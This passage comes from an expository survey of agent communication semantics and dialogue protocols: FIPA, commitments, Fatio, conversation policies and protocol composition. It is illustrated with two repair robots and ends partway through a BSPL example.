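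Amgoud and colleagues combine the two approaches. Each type of message sets a condition on the sender's reasoning and changes a public record of statements and unanswered challenges. To assert a statement p, agent A must have an argument for it, which is a minimal, consistent set of statements in its knowledge base that imply p. The assertion then adds p to A's public record. If agent B challenges p, A must give its argument or retract p.

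Having an argument for a claim is a weaker condition than believing it. Suppose A has recorded that panel 7 wobbled this morning and has a rule of thumb that wobbling panels are loose. A also has reliable information that an engineer has since tightened the panel and that tightened panels are not loose. A therefore has an argument that the panel is loose and a stronger one that it is not. An agent that Amgoud and colleagues call "thoughtful" could assert only that the panel is not loose, because the stronger argument defeats the other. A "confident" agent could assert either. Amgoud and colleagues chose confident agents for their language because they wanted it to suit negotiation, in which agents don't tell the whole truth.

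The combination lets B check part of the private condition. B can demand an argument from A and check whether it supports p, but B can't tell whether A had an argument when A spoke or whether A accepts the premises.

Singh's earlier chapter *Communications* combines public and private conditions in another way, by defining when an agent has satisfied a message "whole-heartedly". B satisfies A's request for a bolt only if A gets the bolt and, until then, B intends to make this happen and knows how. If another robot happens to deliver a bolt while B is sweeping, B has not satisfied the request. The definition distinguishes compliance from luck, but it refers to intentions again.

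### What different kinds of semantics can prove

The dispute between Singh and the designers of FIPA's language is about which conditions a definition may mention. McBurney and Parsons place it in a wider classification, adapted from the theory of programming languages:

| Kind of semantics | How it defines a message | What a designer can prove with it |
|---|---|---|
| Private axiomatic | Conditions before and after the message, at least some of them inside the agents | What a compliant sender believes and intends |
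| Public axiomatic | Conditions before and after the message that all participants can observe | Whether an agent was allowed to send the message, and what it now owes |
| Operational | A step that takes an abstract machine, made up of the agents and their dialogue, from one state to another | Whether a dialogue can end or get stuck, and which decisions the agents must be able to make |
| Denotational | A mathematical object that the expression stands for | General properties of a language or protocol, such as the quality of the agreements it leads to |

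FIPA's definition of `inform` is private axiomatic. Singh's commitments are mostly public, although the commitment to be sincere refers to a private state.

An operational semantics can expose faults that neither definition of `inform` would reveal. Suppose the rules let B ask for the bolt's size only once and agree to fetch a bolt only after A answers, but let A answer only after B agrees. Although each rule looks harmless by itself, following the dialogue from state to state shows that neither robot has a legal message left after B's question. However, such a semantics usually assumes something about how agents make decisions, and real agents may work differently.

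Denotational semantics suits more general results. McBurney and Parsons used it to generalise an earlier theorem that a bargaining procedure produces Pareto-optimal deals, meaning that no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for another. The method is useful only if the meaning of a compound expression follows from the meanings of its parts. Werner's operators have this property for "and", "or" and "not", since each sentence stands for a function on the listener's state.

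A language can have several of these semantics at once, because they serve different purposes. Singh's commitments, for example, also have a denotational semantics. His logic assigns to each debtor and creditor a set of possible courses of events, and the debtor is committed to whatever holds in all of them. A designer can use this to work out what follows from a commitment, but checking whether S has delivered the bolts still requires observation.

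### An assertion that its sender does not believe

Suppose A wants the charging station that B is using. A has tested panel 7 and believes it is firm, but tells B that it is loose so that B will leave to fetch a bolt. By FIPA's definition, A has performed `inform` without meeting its preconditions. But B has no evidence of this, and by the fifth property it is entitled to conclude that A believes the panel is loose. B therefore acquires a false belief about A even though it has reasoned correctly from the standard.

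If commitments define the message, B can push the panel, find it firm and hold A responsible. This shows that the report was false, but not that A lied, because A may have honestly reported a loose panel and been mistaken. The test can also miss a lie. If A's own faulty test found the panel firm and A lied by reporting it loose, the panel could really be loose, and B's push would confirm the report.

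| Case | FIPA's requirement of belief | Singh's commitment to truth | Singh's commitment to sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lies, and the panel is firm | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| A lies, and the panel happens to be loose | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| A is honest but mistaken | Kept | Broken | Kept |

B can observe only the middle column. The two columns about belief agree in every case, so turning sincerity into a public commitment does not make it easier to verify. Singh concedes that agents in open systems can't safely determine whether others are sincere, so this part of his semantics fails his own requirement that a semantics be verifiable, though he relies mainly on the other two parts for designing protocols. The practical commitment does rule out the lucky lie, because A had no good reason for its report. But B can't detect this from a single true report and would need to know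 how A behaves in similar situations.

Contradictions provide some evidence of insincerity. If A tells B that the panel is loose and at the same moment tells a third robot that it is firm, at least one statement is probably insincere, though a fault in A's software might be to blame. McBurney and Parsons take a more permissive view in Fatio, a set of five additions to FIPA's language. To assert something in Fatio, a speaker must want the others to think it believes what it says, and must defend the statement if challenged, but a liar can meet both conditions.

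B's immediate concern is whether the report is true. Jones and Artikis cite biologists studying deception in animals who make a similar point, that a false alarm harms the receiver equally whether or not the sender can intend anything. Sincerity matters more for the future. A new sensor may solve the problem if A was mistaken, but a lying A would go on lying with a better one. B can use a record of broken commitments to decide to stop relying on A, but not to work out which repair A needs.

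### Messages from language models

Beliefs are harder to identify in agents built on language models. The owner of a model can read every number in its network, but none is labelled as a belief about panel 7. If the model writes out its reasoning before it sends a message, the owner can compare the reasoning with the message. A mismatch would be informative, but a match is weak evidence of sincerity, because the same model produced both texts.

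Commitments avoid this problem, since they depend only on messages and what happens afterwards. But Singh could assume that every message is labelled with its type, so nobody has to work out whether it is a report or a promise. In English, the type is often unclear. He points out in *Research Directions in Agent Communication* that a price quote may report the last price in a stock market, make a firm offer in a shop, or do both in an auction. If a supplier's agent writes "Ten bolts are £5", A can't tell from the words alone whether the supplier has to sell at that price.

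The message wrapper used in older agent languages would help here. The supplier's agent could write its explanation in English and mark the message as an `inform` or an `offer`, with a deadline in a separate field. The label would make clear which commitment the message creates, even if nobody knows what the model believes. If the model marks an estimate as an offer by mistake, the supplier is in the same position as the person who raised a hand at the auction.

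## What does dialogue competence add to understanding single messages?

Robot B stands in the store in front of two sizes of bolt, 8 mm and 10 mm, and asks A which one to bring. A parses the question, knows what both sizes are and records that B wants to know which one fits. A has understood the message, but nothing in its program makes it reply, so A keeps waiting for a bolt and B for an answer.

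Suppose the programmers make both robots send a message after a minute of silence. A then sends "bring the 8 mm bolt" just as B sends "I will bring the 10 mm bolt". Both robots give way in a disagreement, so A now agrees to 10 mm while B agrees to 8 mm, and the messages cross again. Even if the robots settle on a size, the conversation will never end if each has to acknowledge every message it receives, because that includes the other's acknowledgements.

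Syntax, semantics and pragmatics worked in all of these cases. *What Is a Conversation Policy?*, by Greaves, Holmback and Bradshaw, describes the same difficulty in real systems. They found it easy to construct agents that share a way of delivering messages, an ontology, and a language with an agreed syntax and semantics, but still can't usefully cooperate. Designers had commonly thought that sharing these was enough. It is not, partly because under most theories the meaning of a request does not oblige anyone to reply. According to two notes beside the paper's diagram of a contracting conversation in KAoS, which Bradshaw helped to develop, the contractor may wait indefinitely if nobody bids or if the subcontractors never report back.

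### The parts of a dialogue game

McBurney and Parsons turn to dialogue games for a remedy. In these games, two or more players make moves by sending messages according to fixed rules. Philosophers have studied such games since Aristotle and have used them to examine fallacious arguments. Unlike the games of economic theory, they have no payoffs, and often nobody wins. They appeal to agent designers because the rules reduce the number of messages an agent can choose from. With KQML or FIPA's language, an agent has so many possible messages at each turn that the number of possible conversations soon becomes unmanageable.

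A specification of a dialogue game has seven parts, for which the robots' designers might choose these rules:

| Part | What it settles | A rule for the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Commencement | When a dialogue begins | A dialogue about a job begins with a request |
| Locutions | Which types of message exist | Request, agree, refuse, ask, answer, report, confirm |
| Combination of locutions | Which messages may or must follow others | An answer must follow a question |
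| Commitments | What a message commits its sender or receiver to | A robot that agrees to a job has to do it |
| Combination of commitments | What happens when commitments conflict | If A names a second size, it replaces the first |
| Speaker order | Who may send a message when | The robots take turns |
| Termination | When the dialogue ends | The dialogue ends when A confirms that the bolt has arrived |

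With these rules, A has to answer B's question, the robots' messages no longer cross, and nobody acknowledges the last message. An earlier five-part list by McBurney, Parsons and Johnson, in *When are two protocols the same?*, omits the rules for speaker order and for combining commitments, and some languages still lack them. FIPA's language, for example, lets any agent speak at any time.

Commitments can combine in several ways. Suppose A asserts that panel 7 is loose and later that it is firm. Under one set of rules, only the later statement stays in force. Under another, the earlier one stays in force until A withdraws it. A stricter game would forbid the second assertion until A has withdrawn the first. Any of these rules can work, but the robots will misjudge each other if they follow different ones.

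### Six types of dialogue

Which rules are suitable depends on what the participants are trying to do. The argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe classify human dialogues by what each participant knows at the start, what each wants, and what they want together. McBurney and colleagues add how the types normally end:

| Type | Situation at the start | Example on the site | Normal ending |
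|---|---|---|---|
| Information-seeking | One participant has a question and thinks another knows the answer | B asks A for the size of the bolt | The one who asked accepts an answer |
| Inquiry | Nobody knows the answer, and the participants look for it together | The robots try to work out why panels keep coming loose | All participants, or a chosen group of them, accept an answer |
| Persuasion | One participant wants another to accept a claim that it does not yet accept | A tries to convince B that panel 7 is loose | The other participant publicly accepts the claim |
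| Negotiation | The participants bargain over something scarce | Both robots need the only charging station | They accept a division |
| Deliberation | The participants share responsibility for deciding what to do | The robots decide which panel to repair first | They accept a course of action |
| Eristic | The participants quarrel as a substitute for fighting | None that a designer would want | None, since no rules govern the quarrel |

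Negotiation and deliberation are easy to confuse because both end with commitments to act. When robots negotiate over charging time, each tries to get as much as it can. In a deliberation, the best choice for the group may differ from what any one member prefers, and making it may require more knowledge than any one member has.

The type of a dialogue is a weak guide to what its participants want. McBurney and Parsons object to Walton and Krabbe's idea that a dialogue has a goal, arguing that only participants have goals and that these may differ from the dialogue's ostensible purpose. For example, an agent may enter a negotiation to delay an agreement, gather information or signal something to an outsider. Later research has also found types missing from Walton and Krabbe's list, and most real conversations mix several types, as when a buyer asks about a product and then bargains over it.

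### Commitment stores and uptake

To apply rules about commitments, the participants need a record of them. The philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed a commitment store, a list of the statements that a speaker has to keep consistent. In agent systems, each participant usually has a store that all the others can read, as in the work of Amgoud and colleagues. Both assertions and questions can create entries. If B asks A for the size of the bolt, the record may show that A owes an answer until A gives one.

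Hamblin says of a speaker's commitment store that "it need not correspond with his real beliefs", so B can object to an inconsistency in A's statements without knowing which of them A believes. This sort of commitment only restricts what a speaker may or must say, which makes it narrower than a social commitment to deliver ten bolts. Walton and Krabbe, by contrast, treat the duty to defend a statement as a special case of a duty to act. McBurney and Parsons also prefer to define commitments by actions or facts outside the dialogue, since agents talk to each other to achieve goals outside it.

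Agents also need to know when an entry takes effect. The German philosopher Adolf Reinach pointed out, long before Austin and Searle, that acts such as promising normally need *uptake*, an endorsement by the hearer. If A promises B the charging station at noon, A has no obligation until B accepts. B may be switched off, or may not want the station then. A promise therefore involves both agents, and a theory of single messages can describe only one agent's part in it.

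Who can cancel an act also depends on its type. McBurney and Parsons compare "I command you to wash the car" with "I promise you to wash the car". The sentences have the same form, but the command obliges the hearer to wash the car, while the promise obliges the speaker. Once these acts are in force, only the speaker can revoke the command, and only the hearer can revoke the promise, by releasing the speaker. McBurney and Parsons represent these powers as permissions in a shared memory, where issuing an act writes a record, endorsing it copies the record, and revoking it deletes the record. A program can therefore enforce the difference by controlling who may delete each record.

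Uptake creates a new difficulty when messages can get lost. If B accepts A's promise but the acceptance never arrives, B counts on having the charging station while A thinks it can still use the station itself. A could confirm that the acceptance arrived, but that message can get lost too. The rules have to specify when the promise counts as accepted and what the robots should do if they hear nothing.

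### An argument in six moves

McBurney and Parsons's protocol Fatio shows how a commitment store works in detail. Pasetto and Benzmüller (2024), in *Implementing the Fatio Protocol for Multi-Agent Argumentation in LogiKEy*, set out the effect of each locution on the store, whose entries Fatio calls dialectical obligations:

- `assert` obliges the speaker to justify a statement if anyone asks.
- `question` asks for a justification and leaves the store unchanged.
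- `challenge` also asks for one, but obliges the challenger to justify its own refusal to assert the statement.
- `justify` gives an argument, which the speaker then has to defend as well.
- `retract` removes an obligation.

Let p be the statement that panel 7 is loose. A has two arguments for p. The first, W, is that the panel wobbled this morning, and the second, T, is that it moved when A pushed it a moment ago. B knows that an engineer tightened the panel at midday. The entry (A, p, +) means A has to justify p if asked, and (B, p, −) means B has to justify not asserting p.

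| Move | Message | A's store afterwards | B's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | assert(A, p) | (A, p, +) | Empty |
| 2 | question(B, A, p) | (A, p, +) | Empty |
| 3 | justify(A, W supports p) | (A, p, +), (A, W, +) | Empty |
| 4 | challenge(B, A, p) | (A, p, +), (A, W, +) | (B, p, −) |
| 5 | justify(A, T supports p) | (A, p, +), (A, W, +), (A, T, +) | (B, p, −) |
| 6 | retract(B, p) | (A, p, +), (A, W, +), (A, T, +) | Empty |

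A reports that the panel is loose, and B asks why. A answers that the panel wobbled, but B challenges the report because the engineer came after the wobble. A then mentions its recent test, and B withdraws the challenge. A still has to defend all three of its statements, so another robot could join in and ask A about the wobble.

Some of the rules have problems that this exchange doesn't show. After a question or a challenge, A must reply immediately with a justification. If B's challenge at move 4 had made A realise its mistake, A would still have had to argue for p before it could retract p. B's own obligation is also hard to enforce, because the preconditions of `question` and `justify` both refer to an entry marked +. Read strictly, they don't allow A to ask B for its reasons or B to provide them. The engineer's visit, which was the most useful thing B knew, never comes up in the exchange.

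Fatio also has no locutions for starting or ending a dialogue, because McBurney and Parsons meant it to extend FIPA's language. B may question an assertion at any time after A makes it, and may then question each argument A gives. B could therefore keep A answering "why?" indefinitely unless some other rule stops it. McBurney and Parsons list repetition and termination among the questions on which protocol designers still have little guidance.

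Pasetto and Benzmüller found further problems when they encoded the definitions in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking proofs. According to Fatio's postcondition for `question`, A has already given a justification, which can't be true when B has only just asked for one. They dropped this condition and suggest leaving the duty to reply to the rules for combining locutions. Another definition could mean either that B wants A to give some justification or that there is a particular one B wants to hear. They proved that the second reading implies the first and found a counterexample to the reverse. Pasetto and Benzmüller kept the first, weaker reading, which suits a robot that asks a question without knowing the answer. They have tried only a few small dialogues so far. McBurney, in *Protocols of Peter McBurney*, mentions work from 2010 that put Fatio to practical use on conflicts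 between the routing policies of separately run parts of the internet.

### What an agent may say and what it should say

The protocol determines which moves A and B may make, but they need a strategy to choose among them. At move 3, A had to justify p but could have used either argument. If it had given the recent test instead of the wobble, B would probably have had no reason to challenge it, and the exchange would have ended after three moves. But every argument A gives is one more statement to defend, so giving both at once would be unwise.

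B could also have challenged A at move 2, but a challenge, unlike a question, would have placed an obligation on B. A robot that only needs to know why the panel is loose should ask, while one that has evidence against the report can reasonably challenge it. Fatio leaves this choice to decision mechanisms inside the agents, which it mentions but does not specify.

Holmback, Greaves and Bradshaw (1998), in *Agent A, Can You Pass the Salt?*, propose as a general principle for such choices that an agent should use the speech act with the strongest conditions of satisfaction that still fits its purpose. An agent that wants another to send four widgets should request them rather than ask whether the other has four, because nobody can satisfy the request without having the widgets. If it only wants to know what is in stock, the request would be too strong. The principle assumes that agents cooperate.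 A bargaining buyer might sensibly ask about the stock first, to avoid showing how much it needs the widgets.

Designers can often decide whether a choice belongs to the protocol or to the strategy. Holmback and colleagues give the example of acknowledging a report. In some applications an acknowledgement wastes time, and in others the sender can't continue without one. A designer can therefore forbid it, require it, or let each agent decide according to how busy the channel is. Letting agents decide is more flexible, but then the sender can't tell from the rules whether silence means something has gone wrong. B can check whether A has broken the protocol, because it is public, but can't check this for A's strategy, which A has good reason to keep secret in a negotiation.

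### Deriving the conversation from a joint goal

Agents that understood each other's goals well enough might not need a protocol. FIPA (2001), in the introduction to its library of protocols, says that designers can give agents enough knowledge of meanings, goals and beliefs for the usual patterns of conversation to arise from the agents' planning. But it warns that this places "a heavy burden of capability and complexity" on the agents, and recommends writing the patterns down in advance so that simpler agents can follow them.

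Smith and Cohen chose a familiar pattern to show how much one can derive. One agent makes a request, and the other agrees, refuses or makes a counteroffer. If they agree, one agent eventually reports that it has done the job, and the other declares itself satisfied or disagrees. Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores had drawn this as a diagram, with circles for the conversation's states and arrows for the speech acts that lead from one to the next. Smith and Cohen complain that such diagrams usually don't define the speech acts or explain why one should follow another.

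Their explanation starts from what A takes on by making a request. Suppose A asks B for a bolt because panel 7 needs repairing. A's commitment then depends on what A believes:

| What A believes | What A is committed to |
|---|---|
| B has not yet fetched the bolt | B's fetching it |
| B has fetched the bolt | A and B both believing this |
| B can never fetch the bolt | A and B both believing this |
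| Panel 7 no longer needs repairing | A and B both believing this |

"Both believing" means mutual belief, in which each agent also believes that the other believes it, and so on. The conversation can end only when neither agent has a commitment left. A refusal ends it at once, because B has made no commitment and A no longer has one. If B agrees, the robots have a joint goal, and neither may simply leave.

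When B brings the bolt, it has to report this, because the robots don't yet both believe the job is done. The report alone is not enough, since A might disagree. When A replies that it believes the report, the robots have their mutual belief, and both are free. This is how Smith and Cohen explain why the one who made the request normally has the last word. They also build a counteroffer from simpler acts, with B refusing the original request and asserting that it would commit itself if A made a slightly different one. They conclude that some arrows in Winograd and Flores's diagram are right, some are wrong, and others are missing.

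The derivation has two important gaps, and Smith and Cohen acknowledge the first. If B agrees and then changes its mind, one would like to say that B has violated the joint goal, but in their logic one can only conclude that there never was a joint goal. The second gap affects the robots in the store more directly. A request commits A, but it does not yet commit B to anything, not even to replying. Smith and Cohen write that A can assume B will agree or refuse, but they don't prove it, so the derivation allows B to understand the request and stay silent.

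Their theorems also depend on reliable channels. If messages can get lost, A doesn't know whether its last reply reached B, and the robots may never reach the mutual belief that would free them.

### The case for explicit policies

Greaves and colleagues argue that an agent usually can't derive the conversation, because it can't tell what another agent is trying to achieve. In a rich language, an agent can pursue one goal with several messages and use one message for several goals. For example, B may tell A "the store has two sizes of bolt" to pass on a fact, to ask which size A wants, or to explain a delay. People can infer the goal because, unlike agents, they share a great deal of context.

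Greaves and colleagues would have agents agree on conversation policies, public rules that limit which messages an agent may send and what it may mean by them. Under the KAoS policy for `inform`, the sender can only be trying to make the receiver believe something. A can then add the two sizes to its records without considering whether B wants help. If B does want help, it has to ask. (McBurney and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for a short sequence of messages within a longer dialogue, whereas a dialogue game covers the whole.)

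Greaves and colleagues concede that an agent with a powerful reasoning engine and plenty of time might in principle need no policies. Very simple agents might not need them either, if their language has only one way to express each command. Policies are therefore meant for agents between these extremes. Part of the argument thus depends on how much time and computation reasoning takes, which can change. Kumar and Cohen later proposed, in *STAPLE*, a programming language whose logical semantics is the theory of joint intentions, so that programmers could apply the theory directly in their agents. That weakens the claim that derivation is impractical, although a language for programming cooperative teams doesn't help much with agents outside the team.

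Policies also have drawbacks. If the robots' policy allows only an agreement or a refusal after a request, B can't ask which size A wants. A sensible policy leaves room for such clarifications, but Holmback and colleagues admit that even an exhaustive set of policies can't anticipate every circumstance. FIPA's library leaves out some ordinary ones, such as lost messages, messages in the wrong order, timeouts and cancellations. FIPA therefore warns that agents may follow its protocols correctly and still be unable to work together.

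In *Agent Communication*, Chopra and Singh (2012) make the more basic objection that protocols drawn as state diagrams omit the meanings of the messages. Suppose A and B both know that "agree" may follow "request", but A takes "agree" as a firm commitment and B takes it as a statement of B's current plan. They can follow the whole diagram without an error and still disagree about whether B owes A a bolt.

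Supporters of the two approaches collaborated on *Designing conversation policies using joint intention theory* (Smith, Cohen and colleagues, 1998), which used the logic of joint goals to examine existing KAoS policies, including one for offers. When A made an offer, B could acknowledge it, decline it or say nothing. The analysis showed that the policy allowed two incompatible readings of silence. In one, A goes ahead unless B declines, like a bystander who opens a door for someone carrying packages. In the other, A does nothing unless B explicitly accepts, so an agent that receives a flood of unwanted offers can ignore them.

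KAoS used the second reading, and Smith and colleagues rewrote the policy to make that reading explicit. In the new version, A makes a conditional offer, and B must accept before A is committed. If B says nothing for a set time, that counts as declining. Once B accepts, the two agents have a joint goal.

The logic helped to work out what each reading would commit the agents to, but it could not determine which reading was right. Both readings are coherent, and A and B only need to use the same one. A faster reasoner would be no better at guessing which reading a stranger had adopted. Greaves and colleagues therefore concede too much when they allow that a sufficiently powerful agent might do without policies. Such an agent could do without many of them, but it would still need agreed conventions about silence, turns and time limits, because the meanings of the messages do not settle these.

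Smith and Cohen are more successful at explaining what agents owe each other once they have agreed on something, and their theory is more useful than a diagram to a designer who wants to know whether a conversation can safely end. The designer can do this reasoning once, in advance, and give the robots only the resulting rules. With a rule that A has to answer within a minute, and that B may choose the size if A doesn't, the robots would have got a bolt to the wall without reasoning about each other's beliefs.

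## How are dialogue protocols formed from a repertoire?

A designer can write a protocol for each kind of conversation she foresees, but robots that take on a new task may have to combine conversations they already know how to hold. Werner describes this kind of ability in most detail for plans. He distinguishes four sets of plans for an agent:

| Set | What it contains | Example for robot B |
|---|---|---|
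| Absolute plan competence | Every partial or complete plan that the agent's possible actions allow | Any sequence of driving, lifting and turning |
| Plan repertoire | The skill fragments, tactics and strategies that the agent has inherited or learned | Fetching a bolt, tightening a panel |
| Plan competence given the repertoire | Every plan the agent could build from its repertoire with unlimited time but no new skills | Repairing all the loose panels, in any order |
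| Dynamic strategies | The plans the agent can build from its repertoire in real time, given what it knows | Fetching a bolt and tightening panel 7 before dark |

The last two sets can differ enormously in size. If ten panels are loose, B could repair them in 3,628,800 different orders, far too many to compare while it works. But Werner points out that an agent need not work out its whole plan before it starts, and may even learn a new skill while carrying it out.

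For dialogue, Werner says only that agents may form protocols and strategies from a repertoire, and gives no algorithm in that passage. The four sets carry over fairly easily, with locutions in place of actions and short dialogues in place of skill fragments. But B can carry out a plan alone, whereas a protocol is useful only if B's partner follows it too. A method for forming protocols must therefore specify how the fragments fit together and how both partners come to use the same combination.

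### Ten conversations from three fragments

Suppose both robots know three short dialogues:

- **Query.** B asks A whether any panel needs work. A informs B or declines to answer.
- **Persuasion.** A asserts that panel 7 must be repaired today. B accepts this at once or challenges it. After a challenge, A either justifies the claim, which B then accepts, or retracts it.
- **Negotiation.** B offers to do the repair in return for an hour at the charging station. A accepts, rejects or makes a counteroffer, which B accepts or rejects.

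The robots begin with the query and enter each later dialogue only if the previous one succeeded. The number of complete conversations is then

1 + 1 + 2 × 4 = 10

In one conversation A declines to answer, and in another A retracts its claim. B can accept the claim in two ways, and after either, the negotiation can proceed in four ways.

The longest conversation has nine moves: ask, inform, assert, challenge, justify, accept, offer, counteroffer, and a final acceptance or rejection. The fragments use eleven locutions. If the robots could use any of them at each move, there would be 11⁹ possible nine-move sequences, or about 2.4 billion. Comparing that number with the protocol's ten conversations exaggerates the benefit, because most of the sequences are nonsense, such as nine retractions in a row. But ten conversations are few enough for a programmer to check by hand.

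Without the condition about success, the robots would always go through all three dialogues, and there would be 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 possible conversations. In eight of them, the robots would bargain over a repair just after A had withdrawn its claim that the repair was urgent.

Chris Reed's dialogue frames (1998) were an early way to represent such combinations. *Modelling Dialogue Types* (2007) quotes him as giving each type of dialogue its own subject matter: beliefs for persuasion, inquiry and information-seeking; contracts for negotiation; and plans for deliberation. A frame contains the dialogue's type, object, topic and sequence of utterances, one of which may be a request to switch to another type of dialogue. McBurney and Parsons, in *A formal framework for inter-agent dialogues*, compare a frame to a tape recording because it contains the utterances but not the rules that produced them.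 B could store one of the ten conversations as a series of frames, but could not derive the other nine from it.

McBurney and Parsons supply such rules in their Agent Dialogue Frameworks. They define each dialogue as a dialogue game with its own rules. Agents can then combine dialogues G and H in five ways:

| Operation | Notation | What the agents do |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | Gⁿ | Complete G n times |
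| Sequencing | G; H | Complete G, then start H |
| Parallelization | G ∩ H | Conduct G and H at the same time until both are complete |
| Embedding | G[H \| Φ] | Conduct G until they have made the moves Φ, complete H, then return to G |
| Testing | ⟨p⟩ | Check whether p is true, and end the current dialogue if it is not |

In this notation, the robots' protocol is roughly

Query; ⟨A has answered⟩; Persuasion; ⟨B has accepted the claim⟩; Negotiation

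The two tests reduce the 24 conversations to ten. Parallel dialogues increase the number. If the robots conducted the longest persuasion, which has four moves, alongside the longest negotiation, which has three, they could interleave the seven moves in 35 ways.

The agents choose among these operations as they talk, in what McBurney and Parsons call the control layer. One agent proposes a dialogue, and it begins only if all participants agree. During any dialogue, a participant may propose returning to the control layer to discuss what to do next.

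They illustrate this with a buyer and a seller of used cars. The buyer asks which models are available. Before answering, the seller proposes an embedded dialogue about the buyer's budget, learns that it is $8,000, and then lists three models. The buyer and seller then agree on a sequence of three persuasion dialogues about what matters most in a car. The second ends without agreement, because the seller wants to give weight to engine condition and the buyer prefers mileage, which he can check. During the third, the buyer proposes a negotiation and offers to accept the number of previous owners as the third criterion if the seller accepts mileage as the second. The seller agrees.

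Walton and Krabbe, whose classification of dialogues the framework uses, do not consider it valid to embed a negotiation in a persuasion. Their objection is understandable, because the buyer has gained a concession without hearing a better argument. McBurney and Parsons let the participants decide whether to allow it.

However, they assume that nobody can force an agent to accept a statement. The robots' persuasion dialogue violates this assumption, because B has to accept whatever justification A gives. Letting B reject the justification would fix this. It would add only one conversation, for a total of eleven, because no negotiation would follow a rejection.

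### Choosing a protocol by its outcome

The control layer lets B propose any combination, but B still needs a way to decide which would be useful. Miller and McBurney (2008), in *Annotation and Matching of First-Class Agent Interaction Protocols*, developed a method for this as part of RASA, a framework in which protocols are documents that agents can read, combine and share at runtime. In RASA, an agent's repertoire is a library of these documents.

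The smallest protocol that sends a message has a precondition, a message and a postcondition. In an auction, for example, an agent may bid X if X is at least as high as the current bid, and afterwards the current bid is X. Agents build larger protocols by putting two protocols in sequence or offering a choice between them. The outcome of a sequence follows from its parts, because each message changes the state in which the next one arrives.

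To search the library, an agent asks what is true at the end of a protocol π. Miller and McBurney distinguish two answers:

- ⟨π⟩φ means that φ is true after at least one way of carrying out π. The protocol is then a *weak match* for the goal φ.
- [π]φ means that φ is true after every way of carrying out π. If π can be carried out at all, it is a *strong match*.

Suppose B wants an agreement about the charging station. Four of the ten conversations end with one, so the robots' protocol is a weak match. If B only wants to find out whether it can have an agreement, it will find out in all ten conversations, so the protocol is a strong match. B cannot work out its chance of success from a weak match. Although four of the ten conversations end in agreement, B does not necessarily have a 40% chance of getting one, because A may reject every offer.

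Without the condition that π can be carried out, B could find an impossible protocol that seemed to guarantee whatever B wanted. An impossible protocol has no outcomes, so any claim about all of its outcomes is trivially true.

Proving these statements again for every goal and every protocol would take too long. Miller and McBurney therefore annotate each protocol, and each of its parts, with the most exact description that fits all of its outcomes. An agent has to calculate each annotation only once and can share it with others. In Werner's terms, this lets B find in real time more of the protocols that it could find with unlimited time. But the search considers one goal at a time, so B might find a protocol that gets it an hour of charging in return for a job that will run down its battery.

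### Changing the protocol during the conversation

In *Compiling dynamic agent conversations*, Bonzon compares FIPA's fixed protocols to early computer programs, which programmers wrote as a single block because they could not yet divide code into procedures. He wants a running dialogue to be able to call another, as a program calls a procedure. In his language, an `enter` message starts a sub-dialogue and a `resume` message restarts a dialogue with new values.

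His simplest example uses only `resume`. A host is free to meet at 13, 15 and 17 o'clock, and an invitee at 14, 16 and 17. In each cycle, the host asks for the invitee's earliest slot from a certain time onwards, and the invitee then asks for the host's earliest slot from *that* time onwards. If the host begins at 13 o'clock, the result is:

| Cycle | Starting time | Invitee's earliest slot | Host's earliest slot from then | Next step |
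|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 14 | 15 | Resume from 15 |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 17 | Resume from 17 |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 17 | Confirm 17 |

The same short dialogue works however many slots the two agents have. Bonzon translates it into a plan for each agent, with one rule per message. A rule applies only once a flag shows that the previous exchange is complete, so neither agent can run ahead of the other.

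McGinnis and Miller's *Amongst First-Class Protocols* describes the Lightweight Coordination Calculus (LCC), a language that removes the need for both agents to have their parts of the dialogue before they start. Its basic steps are sending and receiving a message, which it joins with `then` and `or`. Each message contains its usual content and the part of the protocol that the agents have still to carry out. When B asks A whether a panel needs work, the message also specifies that A may either inform B, followed by certain further steps, or decline. A can therefore take part in a conversation it has never had before, provided it can read LCC.

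The attached protocol can also include conditions on a message. For example, it might allow A to send `inform` only if A believes the report. B can then see which definition of `inform` A is using.

An agent that receives the rest of the protocol with every message can also change that protocol before passing it on. In *On the Mutability of Protocols*, McGinnis (2006) lets an agent add new paths to a conversation without asking anyone, so that it can use opportunities the designer did not foresee. If the protocol allows A only to inform or decline, A could add a branch in which it first asks which part of the wall B means. McGinnis wanted to keep the reliability of fixed protocols while giving agents back some of the freedom they lose. To keep the changes reasonable, he tried to base them first on FIPA's message definitions, which proved unsuitable, and then on dialogue games, which worked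 better.

The drawback was that after several changes, it could be hard to reconstruct how the agents had arrived at a protocol. McGinnis therefore developed protocol synthesis, which he had published with David Robertson and Chris Walton. Agents build the protocol during the conversation by applying rules based on models of human communication. McGinnis started with 24 transformations of a dialogue and pruned them in three rounds to a smaller vocabulary. Because every addition comes from a known rule, anyone can trace the finished protocol back to its beginning. He showed that synthesis could produce the same information-seeking game that he had earlier written as a ready-made protocol.

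Grammars can generate conversations as well as single messages. In a grammar system, several grammars take turns at rewriting one shared string, and Gemma Bel-Enguix and colleagues have applied this idea to dialogues between agents. For the two robots, the shared string could be the conversation so far, ending with a capital letter for whatever is still open. Each robot has rules for replacing some of the letters:

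    Robot B:  START → ask Q
              C → accept N   or  challenge J
              K → accept N
              N → offer R
              S → accept     or  reject

    Robot A:  Q → inform P   or  decline
              P → assert C
              J → justify K  or  retract
              R → accept     or  reject  or  counteroffer S

B begins by replacing START with "ask Q". A then replaces Q, giving either "ask decline", which ends the conversation, or "ask inform P". The rules generate exactly the ten conversations, although neither robot has the whole protocol. The grammar is regular, but if the robots could embed dialogues inside one another to any depth, checking a conversation would require a stack, as checking nested messages does.

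### Protocols that specify information instead of order

All of these methods arrange moves in an order. Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, proposes specifying only what information each message needs and what it produces, and letting the order follow from this. He calls his language BSPL, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language. Chopra and colleagues use it in their tools of 2025. Their example of a purchase, with robot A buying from a supplier S, looks like this:

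    Flexible Purchase {
      roles A, S
      parameters out ID key, out item, out status, out paid

      A -> S: Request[out ID key, out item]
      S -> A: Shipment[in ID key, in item, out status]
      A -> S: Payment[in ID key, in item, out paid]
    }

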